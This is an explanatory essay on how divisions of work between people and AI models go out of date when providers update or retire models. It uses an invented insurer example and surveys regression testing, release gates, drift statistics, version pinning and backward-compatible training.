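# Function allocation when AI capabilities change with every model release

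## How a division of work between people and AI goes out of date

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a job people do and which parts a machine does. For example, an insurer may have an AI model settle simple claims while a human adjuster handles the unusual ones. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a NASA report by Johnson, defines it as the design decision that assigns work to every human and automated agent in a team. The allocation can be static, so that each function stays with one party, or dynamic, so that functions move between them as the situation changes.

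A division of work between people and a machine rests on somebody's judgement, made at some date, of what the machine can and can't do. When the machine is an AI model, that judgement may soon go out of date, because the provider can replace or alter the model within months. The new version may be stronger at some of the work, weaker at some of it, or merely different. A stale allocation is a division of work that was right for an earlier model but no longer fits the one in use.

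Research on function allocation began with a comparison of people and machines that its own writers expected to go out of date. In 1951 ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, drew up a research plan for American air traffic control, which required some idea of what pilots and controllers would still be doing as the equipment improved. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), they concluded that people surpassed "present-day machines" at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and powerfully, repetitive work, storing information briefly, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. They wrote that any such list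 needs the caveat that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also wanted research on human abilities whose findings would outlast equipment "of a certain kind and date".

Many later readers used the list without its hedge. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that researchers still cited it sixty years later, although computers had by then overtaken people, at least under some conditions, at chess, face recognition, lip-reading and answering general-knowledge questions. When Johnson reprinted the list, he added "(in 1950s)" after "Present-day" in the heading of the machines' column. Fitts had called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list because, in their view, it captured the main regularity of automation, which is that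 a function goes to the machine if the machine does it better and otherwise stays with the person.

That defence keeps the rule but drops some of the entries, which seems about right. But giving each function to whoever does it better is only as reliable as the latest measurement of who that is. Dekker and Woods, two critics whom de Winter and Dodou quote, go further. They reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because giving a function to a computer creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who work with it.

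### What changes in a model, and how the change arrives

A new version of a model may be able to do something the old one couldn't, or fail at something the old one did well. It may also have the same abilities but use them differently. Two terms distinguish these changes. A model's capability is what it can do when somebody prompts and equips it well. Its behaviour is what it does in response to a given prompt in a given setting.

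The distinction between a model's capability and its behavior comes from a 2023 argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models and found that performance had become substantially worse on some tasks and better on others. One task was to say whether a number is prime, but every number tested was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, while the June version almost always answered that it was composite, and in most cases neither carried out the check. The original test had therefore found a change in the answer GPT-4 usually gave rather than a loss of capability, because there was hardly any capability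 to lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave a reason to expect this pattern. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is so expensive that the provider never repeats it for the same model. The fine-tuning that follows is cheap enough to do regularly, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. Updates to a model should therefore change its behaviour while leaving its capabilities roughly the same. The argument is weaker for a wholly new model, which may rest on new pre-training and so may gain or lose capabilities.

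A change in a model's behaviour can cause as much trouble for whoever divides the work as a loss of capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. The June version of GPT-4, for example, put extra text around the code it wrote. This would matter little to a programmer reading the answer, but a program that ran the answer directly would stop working. The difference between capability and behaviour matters more when fixing the problem. A new prompt may restore an old behaviour, but no prompt will restore a lost capability, so the work has to go to a person or another model.

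A regression is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A model can have many regressions even as its average accuracy rises, so it is hard to call a whole model "better". James Zou, one of the three researchers who compared the 2023 versions, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

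Any of these changes can reach users through a release, which is a new model version that the provider announces, or through a silent update, which is a change to a deployed model or the system that serves it that the provider doesn't tell users about. A release gives users a date on which to review the division of work. After a silent update, they can detect the change only from the results, which also shift for other reasons. In his blog entry *20th July 2023*, the software developer Willison (2023) complained of having to build on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months". Yet he doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, and thought it more likely that users were seeing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. The work can also change while the model stays the same. Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*,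 advise testing for this, since a model that used to do well may no longer fit the problem.

### An invented example with three models

This example and its numbers are invented. An insurer's office receives 1,000 claims a month, 800 of them routine and 200 unusual. The staff decide 95% of both kinds correctly. Model 1, the first AI model the office uses, decides 98% of the routine claims and 70% of the unusual ones correctly. The office therefore gives the routine claims to the model and the unusual ones to the staff. Together they decide 974 claims correctly (784 + 190), compared with 950 for the staff alone and 924 for the model alone.

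Then the provider replaces Model 1 with Model 2, which is right on 94% of the routine claims and 97% of the unusual ones. The model's accuracy over all the month's claims, the usual measure of progress, rises from 92.4% to 94.6%. But if the office keeps the same division of work, it now gets 752 routine claims and 190 unusual ones right, or 942 in total, and its wrong decisions rise from 26 to 58 a month.

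Model 2 gets 54 more unusual claims right than Model 1 did and 32 fewer routine ones, so its total across both kinds rises by 22. But the office gives the model only routine claims, so it gets 32 fewer claims right and doesn't benefit from the improvement on unusual ones.

Swapping the roles helps only a little. With the staff on routine claims and Model 2 on unusual ones, the office gets 760 + 194 = 954 claims right a month. That is 12 more than before the swap, but the staff now decide 800 claims a month instead of 200. The total is still 20 fewer than with Model 1, because routine claims are four-fifths of the work and neither the staff nor Model 2 can match Model 1's 98% accuracy on them.

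Now suppose the office had received Model 3 instead of Model 2. Model 3 is right on 99% of the routine claims and 97% of the unusual ones. The old division would get 792 + 190 = 982 claims right, and giving every claim to the model would get 986 right.

| Who decides | Right with Model 1 | Right with Model 2 | Right with Model 3 | Claims the staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 950 | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |
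| Model decides everything | 924 | 946 | 986 | 0 |
| Model routine, staff unusual (the old division) | 974 | 942 | 982 | 200 |
| Staff routine, model unusual | 900 | 954 | 954 | 800 |

The division that was best with Model 1 is the worst of the four with Model 2. Even letting Model 2 decide everything would beat it by four claims and take no staff time.

The important figure in each column is the gap between the model's accuracy and the staff's on a given kind of claim. If there are *n* claims of that kind, and the staff's accuracy is *h* and the model's is *m*, then assigning them to the less accurate side loses *n* × |*m* − *h*| correct decisions. Model 1 was 3 points ahead of the staff on routine claims and 25 points behind on unusual ones. Model 2 is 1 point behind on routine claims and 2 points ahead on unusual ones, so the old division assigns both kinds to the less accurate side and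 loses 800 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.02 = 12 correct decisions. Model 3 is ahead by 4 points on routine claims and 2 on unusual ones, so only the unusual claims, which are still with the staff, are wrongly assigned, and the loss is 200 × 0.02 = 4. The loss depends on these gaps and not on the model's average accuracy, which can rise even when the gap that justified the division changes sign.

The size of the original gap also matters. The office had given Model 1 the routine claims because of a 3-point lead, and a 4-point fall reversed it. Reversing the staff's lead on the unusual claims took a 27-point rise.

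The example also shows roughly how many regressions a pair of averages can hide. Model 1 got 784 of the routine claims right and Model 2 gets 752, so at least 32 must be regressions. There could be as many as 48 if all of Model 2's routine errors are on claims that Model 1 would have decided correctly. Model 3 is better than Model 1 on both kinds of claim but could still have up to 8 regressions among the routine ones.

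The example simplifies real work by assuming that somebody can sort the claims into routine and unusual without mistakes, and that the staff's accuracy stays at 95% whatever work they do. It also assumes that a model can take over one task without changing the rest of the job. Johnson attributes that last assumption to designers who start from what the technology can do, and points out that in practice people often end up monitoring the automation, which they do poorly.

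The assumption about the staff's accuracy is also doubtful. Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his skill in manual control. Suppose the staff's accuracy on routine claims falls from 95% to 93% after Model 1 has handled those claims for a year. Swapping roles with Model 2 then yields 744 + 194 = 938 claims handled correctly, which is worse than keeping the old division.

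### Errors and wasted effort

The outdated division of work causes errors with Model 2, but with Model 3 it mostly wastes effort. The 4 extra errors in 1,000 claims are hardly noticeable, but staff still spend 100 hours a month deciding 200 claims, at half an hour each, that the model would decide slightly better. Software can be wasteful in the same way. The harness (the tools, memory, checks and sequence of steps that developers build around a model) may include steps that compensate for a weakness the newer model no longer has.

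Errors are more likely to be noticed than wasted effort. Wrong decisions on routine claims eventually lead to complaints and appeals, though a small check may not reveal the problem. Among fifty routine claims, a reviewer should expect one error from Model 1 and three from Model 2, and three could be mistaken for a bad week. Nobody complains about wasted effort when staff get 95% of the unusual claims right, and the office never learns that Model 3 would get 97% because it never gives the model those claims. It could keep this division for years and think it was doing well.

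Chignell and colleagues describe a similar pair of mistakes in statistical terms. A Type I error is giving the model autonomy and seeing performance get worse, while performance suffers in a Type II error because people withhold autonomy from a model that is demonstrably better. They recommend a high bar for abandoning the status quo of keeping a person involved. They assume that human ability at a task stays roughly flat while AI ability rises past it, and that the work moves through four stages as this happens. People first supervise the model, then work with it as a partner. Next comes a "zone of uncertainty", in which nobody is sure whether the person or the model is better, and finally the model works largely by itself.

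An allocation can go out of date because AI gets worse at a task, as well as because it improves. With Model 3, the problem is that people hold on to work for too long. With Model 2, it is that the AI has become worse than the staff at routine claims. The office in the example made no Type I error when it gave those claims to Model 1, which was better at them than the staff. The provider's update turned that sound decision into a bad one without anybody at the office deciding anything. Advice to be slow in leaving the status quo is of little help after such an update, since the status quo is now the arrangement that does worst.

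Some of the staff's time with Model 3 may also be well spent. The office may want a person to answer for the difficult decisions, or may need staff to stay in practice for when the model fails. Fitts and colleagues held that the people in a control system should have active work to do, partly because activity keeps them alert and maintains their proficiency. If leaving the 200 claims with the staff serves any of these purposes, it wastes less than 100 hours, and the benefits may even outweigh the time spent.

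Researchers and practitioners have proposed six ways to deal with an out-of-date division of work. The first is to test every release and divide the work again based on the results. The second is to keep the model fixed, or to accept a successor only if it stays correct where users had learned to rely on the old one. The third is to train people on what has changed, as airline pilots do when they move to a variant of an aircraft they already fly. The fourth is to adjust the division during the work. The fifth is for developers to build less around the model's current limits, so that less goes out of date. The sixth is for organisations to divide work by responsibility instead of ability. The choice among these depends on four disputed questions: how much models change with releases and silent updates, whether people notice a changed model and adjust to it, whether testing can keep pace with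 releases, and whether aviation's method works for AI models.

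## Testing each release and dividing the work again

One way to keep the division of work up to date is to reconsider it whenever the model changes. The old division may still be the best one, but nobody has grounds for saying so until they test again, and the provider can't do that testing for them. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that release notes describe general improvements and leave out what matters to a particular application, such as its output format or business rules.

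Keeping the old division of work by default is also a decision, and it was a poor one for the insurer's office with both Model 2 and Model 3. With Model 3, the office could have discovered the wasted effort only by deliberately testing the model on the claims that staff handle.

Developers also have an occasion to divide the work again when providers retire old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the software company Verint, reports that this happens roughly every twelve months. The software has to be changed by the retirement date anyway, so it is a good time to reconsider how to divide the work between people and the model. Few developers seem to do so. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined how open-source applications moved off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves came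 after the provider had shut the old model down. About 93% only replaced the old model's name with a new one, and only 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some developers may have tested without mentioning it (11% added a line of testing code), and some of the applications were probably not in active use, but changing only the name is clearly the usual response.

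### The Model Mastery Lifecycle

Chignell and colleagues offer the Model Mastery Lifecycle as a way to decide, task by task, how much to leave to a model. In its four stages, the gap between the person's ability and the model's determines how the two should work together.

Chignell and colleagues compare the supervision stage to managing a new employee who has only some of the right skills. The manager checks the work often, which takes effort. The interaction stage begins when the model is useful enough to treat as a partner, though still worse than the person.

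No fixed division suits the zone of uncertainty, because nobody can say which cases the model handles better and which the expert does. The expert tries the model on different kinds of case, looks for the unusual ones it gets wrong, and hands work over or takes it back as needed. The model may also offer to take a task that it predicts it will do accurately, but Chignell and colleagues cite research by Adam and others in which people felt their self-image was threatened when a system offered to take over.

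The autonomy stage begins once the model can handle all but a few cases, though people may still monitor it lightly. Chignell and colleagues use the term "mastery" only when the model is indisputably superior, as it is in chess.

Chignell and colleagues doubt that experts can settle the zone of uncertainty by overruling the model whenever they think they know better, because experts may not know when they actually do. They cite a 1965 study by Goldberg in which clinicians received immediate feedback on their accuracy and still did worse than an equation that gave equal weight to four variables. The result is old and comes from one kind of diagnosis, but it supports ranking people and models by measured results.

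A release can move tasks between stages, as it does in the insurer's office. With Model 1, unusual claims belong under supervision because the model is 25 points behind the staff, and routine claims are close to autonomy. Model 2 is within two points of the staff on both kinds of claim, which is too close for an ordinary test to rank the model and the staff reliably, so both kinds belong in the zone of uncertainty. The unusual claims have therefore moved forward through the lifecycle, and the routine ones have moved back. Chignell and colleagues' diagram doesn't include backward movement, although they advise testing for drift. They present the four stages as a hypothesis, which they illustrate with driving, aviation and medicine but don't test.

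### A rule for moving tasks

Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025), in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*, turn the comparison into a formal rule. They place the tasks in a job on a scale *θ* from 0 (easy to automate) to 1 (hard). At time *t* the machine does the set of tasks *A*ₜ and the person does the rest. Each task has one utility if the machine does it, *u*ₘ, and another if the person does it, *u*ₕ. Utility covers quality, time and cost together. The division for the next period is then

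*A*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*A*ₜ) = { *θ* : *u*ₘ(*θ*, *t*) ≥ *u*ₕ(*θ*, *t*) }

The machine gets every task that it does at least as well as the person. The division has settled when applying this rule again changes nothing.

Taken alone, this rule clearly supports reopening the allocation. Only the current utilities appear on its right-hand side, so the old division has no influence on the new one, and a task goes back to the person if the machine gets worse at it.

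Alpay and colleagues then add assumptions that prevent this. They assume that the machine never gets worse at any task, and that each task moves at most once, from the person to the machine. Another assumption would let the person reclaim a task after becoming better at it, but the one-move limit overrides it. Every transfer is therefore permanent, and the machine's share can never shrink.

From this they conclude that the division settles after a finite number of steps. The proof has a gap, because it relies on the claim that infinitely many separate additions can't fit on the scale from 0 to 1. Additions of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on do fit. The machine's share must still approach some limit, but may never reach it.

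The assumption about ability is the more serious problem for anybody using commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), for example, one upgrade of Google's Gemini led to regressions on 4.8% of items with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Not all of Alpay and colleagues' own simulations follow the one-way limit either. In one, the machine's share of complex work falls from 5% in 2025 to 0.6% in 2045 because people remain better at it. They get their best-known figure, that machines will end up with two-thirds of all tasks, by assuming that each year 10% of the remaining human work is automated and new human work appears equal to 5% of what machines do (0.10 ÷ 0.15 = 0.67). They say these rates are "not empirically derived".

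If utility means accuracy, the insurer's office does worse when transfers are permanent. Under the bare rule, it responds to Model 2 by swapping the roles and gets 954 claims right. Under the one-way version, it can't return the routine claims to the staff, so it gives everything to the model and gets 946 right. But utility also includes time. At half an hour a claim, the swap takes 400 hours of staff time a month and full automation takes none, so each of the 8 extra correct decisions requires 50 hours. The office might sensibly prefer full automation, but it should decide by comparing the two options, not because an earlier transfer can't be undone.

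In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose calculating a model's utility as the value of correctly completed work minus the costs of running the model, retries, human review and expected failures. They exclude harms too severe to price, such as a serious clinical error, and instead set a maximum probability for each. They reject any model that exceeds one of these limits, however much staff time it saves.

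The update rule also assumes that a person's ability changes independently of how the work is divided. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) instead models a team in which a person's ability has a 25% chance of rising by one level each time they review a case. If practice matters in that way, the work people give up today affects how well they compare with the model after the next release. An office that reopens its allocation therefore can't rely on old measurements of either its staff or the model.

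### From test cases to a decision

The procedure starts with a regression set, a fixed collection of test cases that the organisation runs on every version to compare them. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 cases, drawn from each main use of the system and including inputs designed to trigger known failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds cases that went wrong in the past. It also calls for a fresh run after any change to the provider, model version, prompt templates or document ranking method, and after a major update to the documents. Scoring should depend on the result, not the wording. For industrial control, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded faults and accepting an update if it passes a validator, even if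 its text differs from the old model's.

These proposals come from software testing, which compares a new model with the old one. For dividing work between people and a model, the regression set must also include the tasks that people currently do, or testing will never show that the model could take them over. It must include the staff's results on the same cases too, because a new model can be better than its predecessor and still worse than the staff. Abbas and colleagues advise running a second, fresh set of cases alongside the fixed one, since the requests change.

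The organisation then scores each class of task separately. An average over all the insurer's claims would have made Model 2 look like an improvement. Somebody must be able to tell which class a task belongs to before the work is done. "Claims the model gets wrong" is not a usable class, because nobody can identify those claims in advance and send them to staff.

The next step is a gate, a check that a new version must pass before the organisation adopts it. Chishti and colleagues base theirs on a "production contract", which lists what the application requires of the model and sets a measurable threshold for each requirement. In their example, an assistant that writes code might have to pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, follow the required format every time and commit no security violations. The gate checks each category against its own threshold, so good database code can't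 make up for a security violation. A failure triggers a review, after which the developers may change the prompt, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

Changing the prompt is the easiest of those remedies, but it can also make performance worse. When Commey added generic rules to the prompt of one small model, Qwen 2.5, it went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9 on a test of answering from cited documents. A prompt written to fix one class of task therefore needs testing on the whole regression set, not just on that class.

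A compatibility gate has two weaknesses as a guide to dividing work. First, it can block a release only when the organisation is free to decline it. A silent update is already in use by the time anybody tests it, so the gate can only raise an alarm and bring in the fallback. Second, the gate checks only whether the model is still good enough for its present job. Model 3 would pass easily, and the staff would go on deciding 200 unusual claims a month. After a model passes, somebody still has to review the tasks that aren't assigned to it.

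A version that passes goes into production gradually. Commey suggests giving a changed prompt 5 to 10% of the traffic at first, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old one if results decline. The same routine would suit a changed model. Two days is long enough to catch broken formats and slow responses, but appeals against wrongly refused claims arrive weeks later, so the office also needs to check a sample of decisions for as long as the model is in use.

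Several proposals for deciding where each task goes make it harder for a model to gain work than to lose it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an AI agent gains autonomy in one skill at a time, only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, and loses it automatically if quality falls. *Soei* (2026) proposes something similar for coding agents, with five levels that run from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. One of its example reasons for demotion is a model upgrade that worsens a measured result. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also allows faster demotion than promotion, and suggests a cooling-off period so that authority doesn't swing back and forth.

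The asymmetry makes sense if a wrong promotion causes harm and a wrong demotion only wastes time. But somebody has to take over a demoted model's work. If the insurer's system automatically took the routine claims away from Model 2, staff who now spend 100 hours a month on claims would have 500 hours of them. An automatic stop is reasonable in an emergency, but for other changes the office needs a named person who knows how many staff are available and has the authority to move a task to or from a model. Otherwise nobody is responsible for changing the division of work, and the old one will probably stay in place.

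### Counting the cases that change hands

Abbas and colleagues provide a statistic for spotting one kind of change between versions. They call it behavioural drift:

*D* = Pr[ *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) ]

Here *x* is a request of the kind the system receives, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome version *t* chooses for it, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. *D* is the probability that the old and new versions choose different types of outcome. In practice, *D* is the share of requests in the regression set for which the two versions' choices differ.

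Suppose the regression set has 200 claims. The old version decides 150 and passes 50 to the staff, while the new version decides 146 and passes on 54. The share going to the staff rises only from 25% to 27%, but the new version passes on 12 claims that the old one decided and decides 8 that the old one passed on. The division of work has therefore changed for 20 claims, so *D* = 20/200 = 0.10, although nobody at the office chose to change it. The 8 claims that no longer reach a person deserve the closest look.

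*D* doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, so somebody has to inspect the cases. Some changes may also be due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same request. Running the old version twice gives a baseline. If the two runs differ on 6 of the 200 claims, *D* would be about 0.03 even without an update.

The statistic also can't detect a change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Model 1 and Model 2 both decide every routine claim they receive, so *D* for those claims is zero even though Model 2 gets 32 more of them wrong each month. Counting "approve" and "refuse" as different outcomes would catch some of these errors but still miss a payment of the wrong amount. Abbas and colleagues therefore say that *D* needs to be used with a separate score for correctness.

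### Suspending an agent until it passes again

*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) makes a stricter proposal, which is to take the model out of service first and test it afterwards. The paper covers financial institutions whose AI agents may execute trades or issue credit decisions. Banks already keep an inventory of the statistical models they use and validate each one, assuming it stays the same until the bank changes it. When an agent runs on a provider's model, the provider can change that model, and the bank's validation then applies to a model that is no longer running.

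Their system regularly checks the model's version with the provider. When the version changes, it immediately suspends the agent and marks it as pending revalidation. It also discards the "Golden Path", a baseline computed from the reasoning the agent wrote out during its last validation, and clears the record of the agent's recent reasoning in production. The agent returns to work only if it passes validation again, which also produces a new baseline and alarm threshold. The bank can't waive revalidation for agents in the top two of its three risk tiers. An agent in the top tier has to supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning, and people have to judge at least a tenth of them.

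Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's reason for discarding the baseline is convincing. Comparing a new model with the old model's reasoning could set off false alarms or, worse, give false reassurance. Suspension also suits an agent that can lose a lot of money before anybody notices. But if twenty agents run on the same model, one release stops all twenty on the same day, and the staff must either take over their work or leave it undone. The rule also doesn't cover silent updates, because the provider may change a model without changing the version it reports. The bank then has to rely on the system's continuous monitoring of the agent's reasoning.

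The paper includes a simulation of 17 agents, with artificial data in place of real reasoning. When one agent failed, the system blocked the six that depended on it, and its monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning the simulation had altered. No agent changed its model version, so the suspension rule remains untested.

### What has a trial behind it

The drift statistic is also only a design, since *RADE* is a conceptual paper without an experiment. *Soei* describes its autonomy levels as proposed, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* leaves experiments on widening and withdrawing authority to future work. Regression sets and gates, however, have had some testing.

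Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, using 25 programming prompts with three to five runs of each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from model to model, while output in a structured data format changed a lot, which supports scoring each category separately. One function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The researchers suspect a silent update, but they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of an update. They set their thresholds by intuition and say that nobody yet knows how to set them properly.

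*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested its gates on prompts with planted faults. The gates caught changes that almost eliminated policy compliance on two sets of support tickets, as any gate should. They also caught changes that lowered compliance by only 0.08 and 0.02, but a gate sensitive enough to fail a version over a drop of 0.02 may also fail some harmless versions. The test did not cover faults introduced by a new model.

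Verint's replacement of a retiring model is by far the most realistic case. The company's system answers contact-centre staff's questions while they deal with customers, and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey and colleagues started with eleven candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku. They dropped two that couldn't reliably produce the required format, three that they couldn't confidently call more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. On the company's own test questions, their automatic grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones, so they had people grade a sample and used the results to correct its scores. Of the five models left, they chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files.

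Casey and colleagues set out to choose a model, but their choice probably also changed how work was divided between the system and the staff. On the company's test questions, the old model, Claude 3 Haiku, replied that it didn't know the answer 11.7% of the time, and the new one, Qwen3-32B, did so 3.2% of the time. When the system doesn't know, the contact-centre worker has to find the answer, so the new model takes on questions that used to fall to a person. Casey and colleagues checked that the new model's answers were more often correct than the old model's. They didn't measure how well the staff had answered the questions the old model left to them, so it is unclear whether the new model answers those questions better than the staff did.

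## Keeping the model fixed or its successor compatible

An organisation can also keep its division of work up to date by staying with its current model. The insurer's division of work was good with Model 1, and would still be good if Model 1 had stayed in use. The office's measurements would still be valid, its procedures would still work, and what its staff had learned about where the model goes wrong would still apply.

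Learning when to trust an AI system takes a long time. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Although the new version is more accurate overall, the doctor may now make wrong decisions about patients she used to get right.

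Users could retrain after every update, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. Developers may update too often for busy experts to keep up, a single update can change a model's errors in many places, and often nobody can summarise the changes in terms a person would understand. On this view, keeping the model fixed is easier than repeatedly retraining people and revising procedures.

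### What version pinning freezes

Version pinning means continuing to call one dated model version instead of whichever is newest. A developer who requests "gpt-5" gets the version OpenAI currently assigns to that name, while one who requests "gpt-5-2025-08-07" keeps the version of 7 August 2025 for as long as OpenAI offers it.

Pinning keeps a new release out of the application until the developer is ready. It protects less against silent updates, because the provider still runs the model and can alter the system that serves it. The provider can also change the rest of its product. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored prompts, its Agent Builder and its tool for evaluating models. A customer who relied on these has to rebuild part of the harness and find another way to run the regression set, even if the pinned model stays the same.

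The code that connects an application to the model can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, newer versions of the company's Python library no longer accept three settings that control how random the output is. Code that uses those settings will fail after a developer upgrades the library, even if the model stays the same.

Pinning is also mostly available to people who call a model from their own software. Users of a chat application get whichever models the provider offers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it to paying subscribers within days because so many users objected. Developers could still call GPT-4o from their own programs, and OpenAI has since set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for two dated versions of it. A team that had pinned one of those versions could therefore keep its division of work for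 seventeen months after teams using GPT-4o in ChatGPT abruptly lost the model.

### How retirement ends a pin

Pinning a commercial model version works only until the provider retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

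The two companies' schedules show how long a pin can last. Times in the last column start from the date in the version's name, which is roughly its release date.

| Version | Date in its name | Notice of retirement | End of access | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
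| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (older of two versions) | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, half of what it promises for generally available models, and the schedule doesn't include a reason for the difference. The 60 days' notice for both Claude models is enough to run a regression set several times but leaves little time to learn from appeals.

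Fine-tuning a model doesn't delay its retirement, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the base model. Buying the same model from another provider may help a little. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a pinned version may stay available for a longer or shorter time there.

Providers retire models because old ones are expensive to keep running. Anthropic needs the capacity for new releases. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it also mentions the complexity of maintaining public access, and it admits that retirement has downsides for users who value a particular model and for researchers who want to compare models over time. The company has promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make old models publicly available again. Until it does, the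 office can't use them. In an email that a developer posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI instead cited reliability and a simpler choice of models.

An organisation can keep a model for longer in two ways. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date. The organisation can also use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It can then keep the model as long as it likes and control the serving system, but it has to maintain both, and the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

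### Measuring whether a successor is compatible

Pinning a model version is usually temporary, so the next best option is a compatible update, one that stays correct on the cases where users had learned to rely on the old model. Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea from software engineering, where a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it.

They define it in two strengths. An update is *locally* compatible with a particular user if the new model is right wherever the old model was right and that user trusted it. It is *globally* compatible if the new model is right wherever the old one was, whether or not anybody trusted it. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each one trusts, so the global version is the safer aim, though few updates will meet it in full. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

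*C* = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, the new one is right on 930, and both are right on 850. Then *C* = 850/900 = 94.4%, and there are 50 regressions. The new model fixes 80 of the old model's 100 errors and makes 70 errors in all. But 50 of those 70 are on cases where users had good reason to trust the old model, and users may no longer be checking those cases.

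As with the insurer's models, the two accuracies only narrow *C* to between 92.2% (830 shared cases) and 100% (all 900). To find the exact value, someone has to run both models on the same cases before the provider retires the old one, or keep a record of the old model's answers to those cases.

The local version is the right one for the insurer's office, because the office relied on Model 1 only for routine claims and regressions on unusual ones don't affect it. Model 1 got 784 routine claims right. Model 2 gets 32 to 48 of those wrong, so its *C* is between 93.9% and 95.9%. Model 3 gets at most 8 of them wrong, so its *C* is at least 99%. If the office refused any successor with a *C* below 98% on routine claims, it would reject Model 2 and accept Model 3.

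Papers in this area calculate regression rates with different denominators, so readers need to check which one each percentage uses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls regressions "negative flips" and divides them by all cases, which gives 50/1,000 = 5% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old model got right, which gives 50/900 = 5.6%, or 1 − *C*.

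### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary training pays no attention to the old model. It minimises a loss *L*, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, and a mistake costs the same whether it is new or old. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

*L*c = *L* + *λ* × *D*, where *D* = *L* if the old model was right on the case, and 0 if it was wrong

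The developer chooses *λ*. In effect, training counts each case the old model got right 1 + *λ* times and every other case once. If *λ* = 2 and the new model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 on a case the old model got wrong and 2.08 on a case it got right. Training therefore puts more weight on preserving old successes than on fixing old failures, but it does not reward the new model for repeating a mistake.

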